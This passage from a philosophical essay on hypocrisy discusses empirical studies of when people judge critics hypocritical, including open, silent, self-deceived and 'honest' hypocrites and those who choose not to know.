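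Admitting that he smokes doesn't restore Dan's authority to condemn his students, but it allows him to speak without claiming that authority. He can tell them that cigarettes are harmful and explain why, but if he tells off the student behind the gym, his own smoking weakens the reproach however open he is about it. This answer is stricter than Fritz and Miller's and seems closer to how such conversations go. People who share a fault usually do better to say "I shouldn't do it either" than to express indignation. But authority also depends on what a speaker knows, and a teacher who has smoked for ten years may be more convincing than his colleagues about how hard it is to stop.

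A self-deceived critic can't use a disowning preface, because he doesn't think he has anything to disown. He claims full authority and loses it when other people notice the fault he has missed. The version of Dana who has admitted her theft to herself could use the preface, but she would have to tell somebody else about the nineteen dollars she stole.

### How people judge open and self-deceived critics

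Alicke and colleagues asked 959 psychology students at an American university whether the people in a series of short stories were hypocritical. Each student saw only one version of any story. The table gives the percentage who said yes for the four stories about honesty.

| Story | Open about it | Silent | Lies about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A teacher who smokes warns students about smoking | 38.9% | 71.4% | 90.3% |
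| A man who eats fast food says people should eat only healthy food | 45.8% | 84.2% | 97.2% |
| A parent who drank and smoked pot at 17 tells a son of that age not to | 56.8% | 53.6% | 69.3% |
| A woman who had premarital sex says it is wrong | 72.7% | 94.4% | 96.1% |

Honesty helped in most of these stories, but it didn't clear anyone completely. When both were open about their behaviour, the parent was judged more harshly than the teacher, although the parent's misbehaviour was long past and the teacher still smoked. This may be because the parent is telling his son what to do, while the teacher only tells his students that smoking is harmful. That would fit Isserow and Klein's view, but the stories differ in other ways too, and the student participants may side with the son. Alicke and colleagues suggest that people who admit their faults still seem hypocritical when they appear to feel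 superior.

Another story supports that suggestion. John believes that cheating on tests is wrong, has never told anyone so, and cheats. Only 48.1% of students called him a hypocrite, but 91.2% did when the story added that he secretly looked down on others who cheat. The share was only slightly higher when he told everybody his views (95.8%) or berated a friend for cheating (97.4%). John's contempt was secret, so most students seem to share Fritz and Miller's view that private blame can be hypocritical too.

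Participants sometimes excused weakness of will. When an anti-drugs campaigner with a severe back injury gave in once and took painkillers, 11.9% called her a hypocrite. The figure rose to 45.5% if she became addicted, 64.4% if she took them once at a party under pressure from friends, and 91.8% if she wasn't in pain and often took them for pleasure. Participants showed no such sympathy for a priest who preached against adultery. When he slept with a married woman once after months of resisting her, 83.2% called him a hypocrite, compared with 91.8% when he began a long affair.

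Students were not clearly harder on people who broke a standard than on people who abandoned it. In one story, Nikki had promised to remain a virgin until she married. When she decided that premarital sex was fine and slept with her boyfriend, 37.6% of students called her a hypocrite. In the version where she slept with him because she gave in to desire, 48.2% did, but the difference could be due to chance. The story gives no reason for her change of mind, so she may not have been rationalising.

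In two stories about self-deception, participants were less likely to call the self-deceived character a hypocrite in one and more likely in the other. Ronald parties a lot, hardly studies, and criticises other students for not being serious. When he knew he was a poor student, 90% called him a hypocrite. When he sincerely believed he was working as hard as he could, fewer did (74.3% in the paper's text, 70.3% in its table of results). Rick is attracted to men and campaigns against homosexuality. When he knew he was gay, 72.3% called him a hypocrite, compared with 85.5% when he had convinced himself that he wasn't.

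Ronald's result is hard to interpret because a separate group of students thought he was deceiving himself about equally in both versions, though they did see a difference in Rick's case. Alicke and colleagues suggest that people have to work harder to deceive themselves about their sexuality than about their study habits, and that Rick's campaigning does more harm. Two stories can't show whether self-deception generally makes a critic look better or worse. But in both, a large majority called the self-deceived critic a hypocrite, so his belief in his own innocence did little for his reputation.

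### Honest hypocrites

In "Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?" (2017), Jillian Jordan and colleagues argued that people dislike hypocrites so much because their condemnation falsely signals that they don't do what they condemn. In their experiments, condemnation did more to persuade people that a speaker behaved well than a direct statement that he did. People also thought worse of hypocrites than of those who simply lied about how they behaved.

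The same paper tested how people judge "honest hypocrites", who condemn something and admit doing it. People didn't judge them negatively, even though their conduct still contradicted their stated values. Admitting an unrelated fault didn't have this effect. So if Dan wants his students to think well of him, he has to admit that he smokes, because saying that nobody is perfect won't help.

This can be consistent with students calling the openly smoking teacher a hypocrite, because Alicke and colleagues asked whether the word applied, while Jordan and colleagues asked what people thought of the person. Someone could call Dan a hypocrite and still respect him for admitting his fault. The theory also helps to explain why people are hard on self-deceived critics, who unintentionally send the same false signal as liars.

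### People who choose not to know

Experiments that Hartford cites suggest that people are more lenient towards another kind of evasion, choosing not to know. In one of them, by Björn Bartling and colleagues, a player divided money and could choose not to find out how his decision would affect another player. An observer could then punish him. Observers punished an unfair result less if the player had chosen not to know about it. But they also punished players for staying ignorant when the result turned out to be fair, so they treated avoiding the information as a fault.

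These results fit the everyday saying that someone "knew it was wrong", which gives volitionism a little support. But they have little bearing on Dana's case. The players avoided learning a fact, as Butler's ruined man did when he left his accounts unopened, while Dana knew every relevant fact about the nineteen dollars and looked for a reason why those facts didn't count against her. In an experiment closer to her case, observers would be asked to punish two players who both knew the result was unfair, one who admitted it and one who had talked himself into thinking he deserved the money.

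### What popular judgment can show

Alicke and colleagues accept that ordinary judgments can be mistaken and sometimes reflect emotion more than careful thought. But they think these judgments determine what hypocrisy is in everyday life, while philosophers can say what it would be if people understood it better. This is reasonable as a claim about what the word means. If most people call a preacher a hypocrite even though he deceives nobody, a philosopher who says that all hypocrisy involves deception is probably using the word in a special sense.

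Popular judgment is also good evidence of what will happen to a critic. A teacher who hides his smoking risks losing his students' respect if they find out, which gives him a practical reason to tell them. But popular judgment doesn't show whether he has the right to tell off a student for smoking. People could agree that he has no such right and be wrong, as Calhoun's supporters were about slavery. In none of these experiments were participants asked directly about the right to criticise, and a person can deserve blame without being a hypocrite.

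People's own interests may also affect whom they judge to be hypocritical. In the same study, students thought that professors who plagiarised were far more hypocritical than other writers who did, but they hardly ever called students who plagiarised hypocritical.
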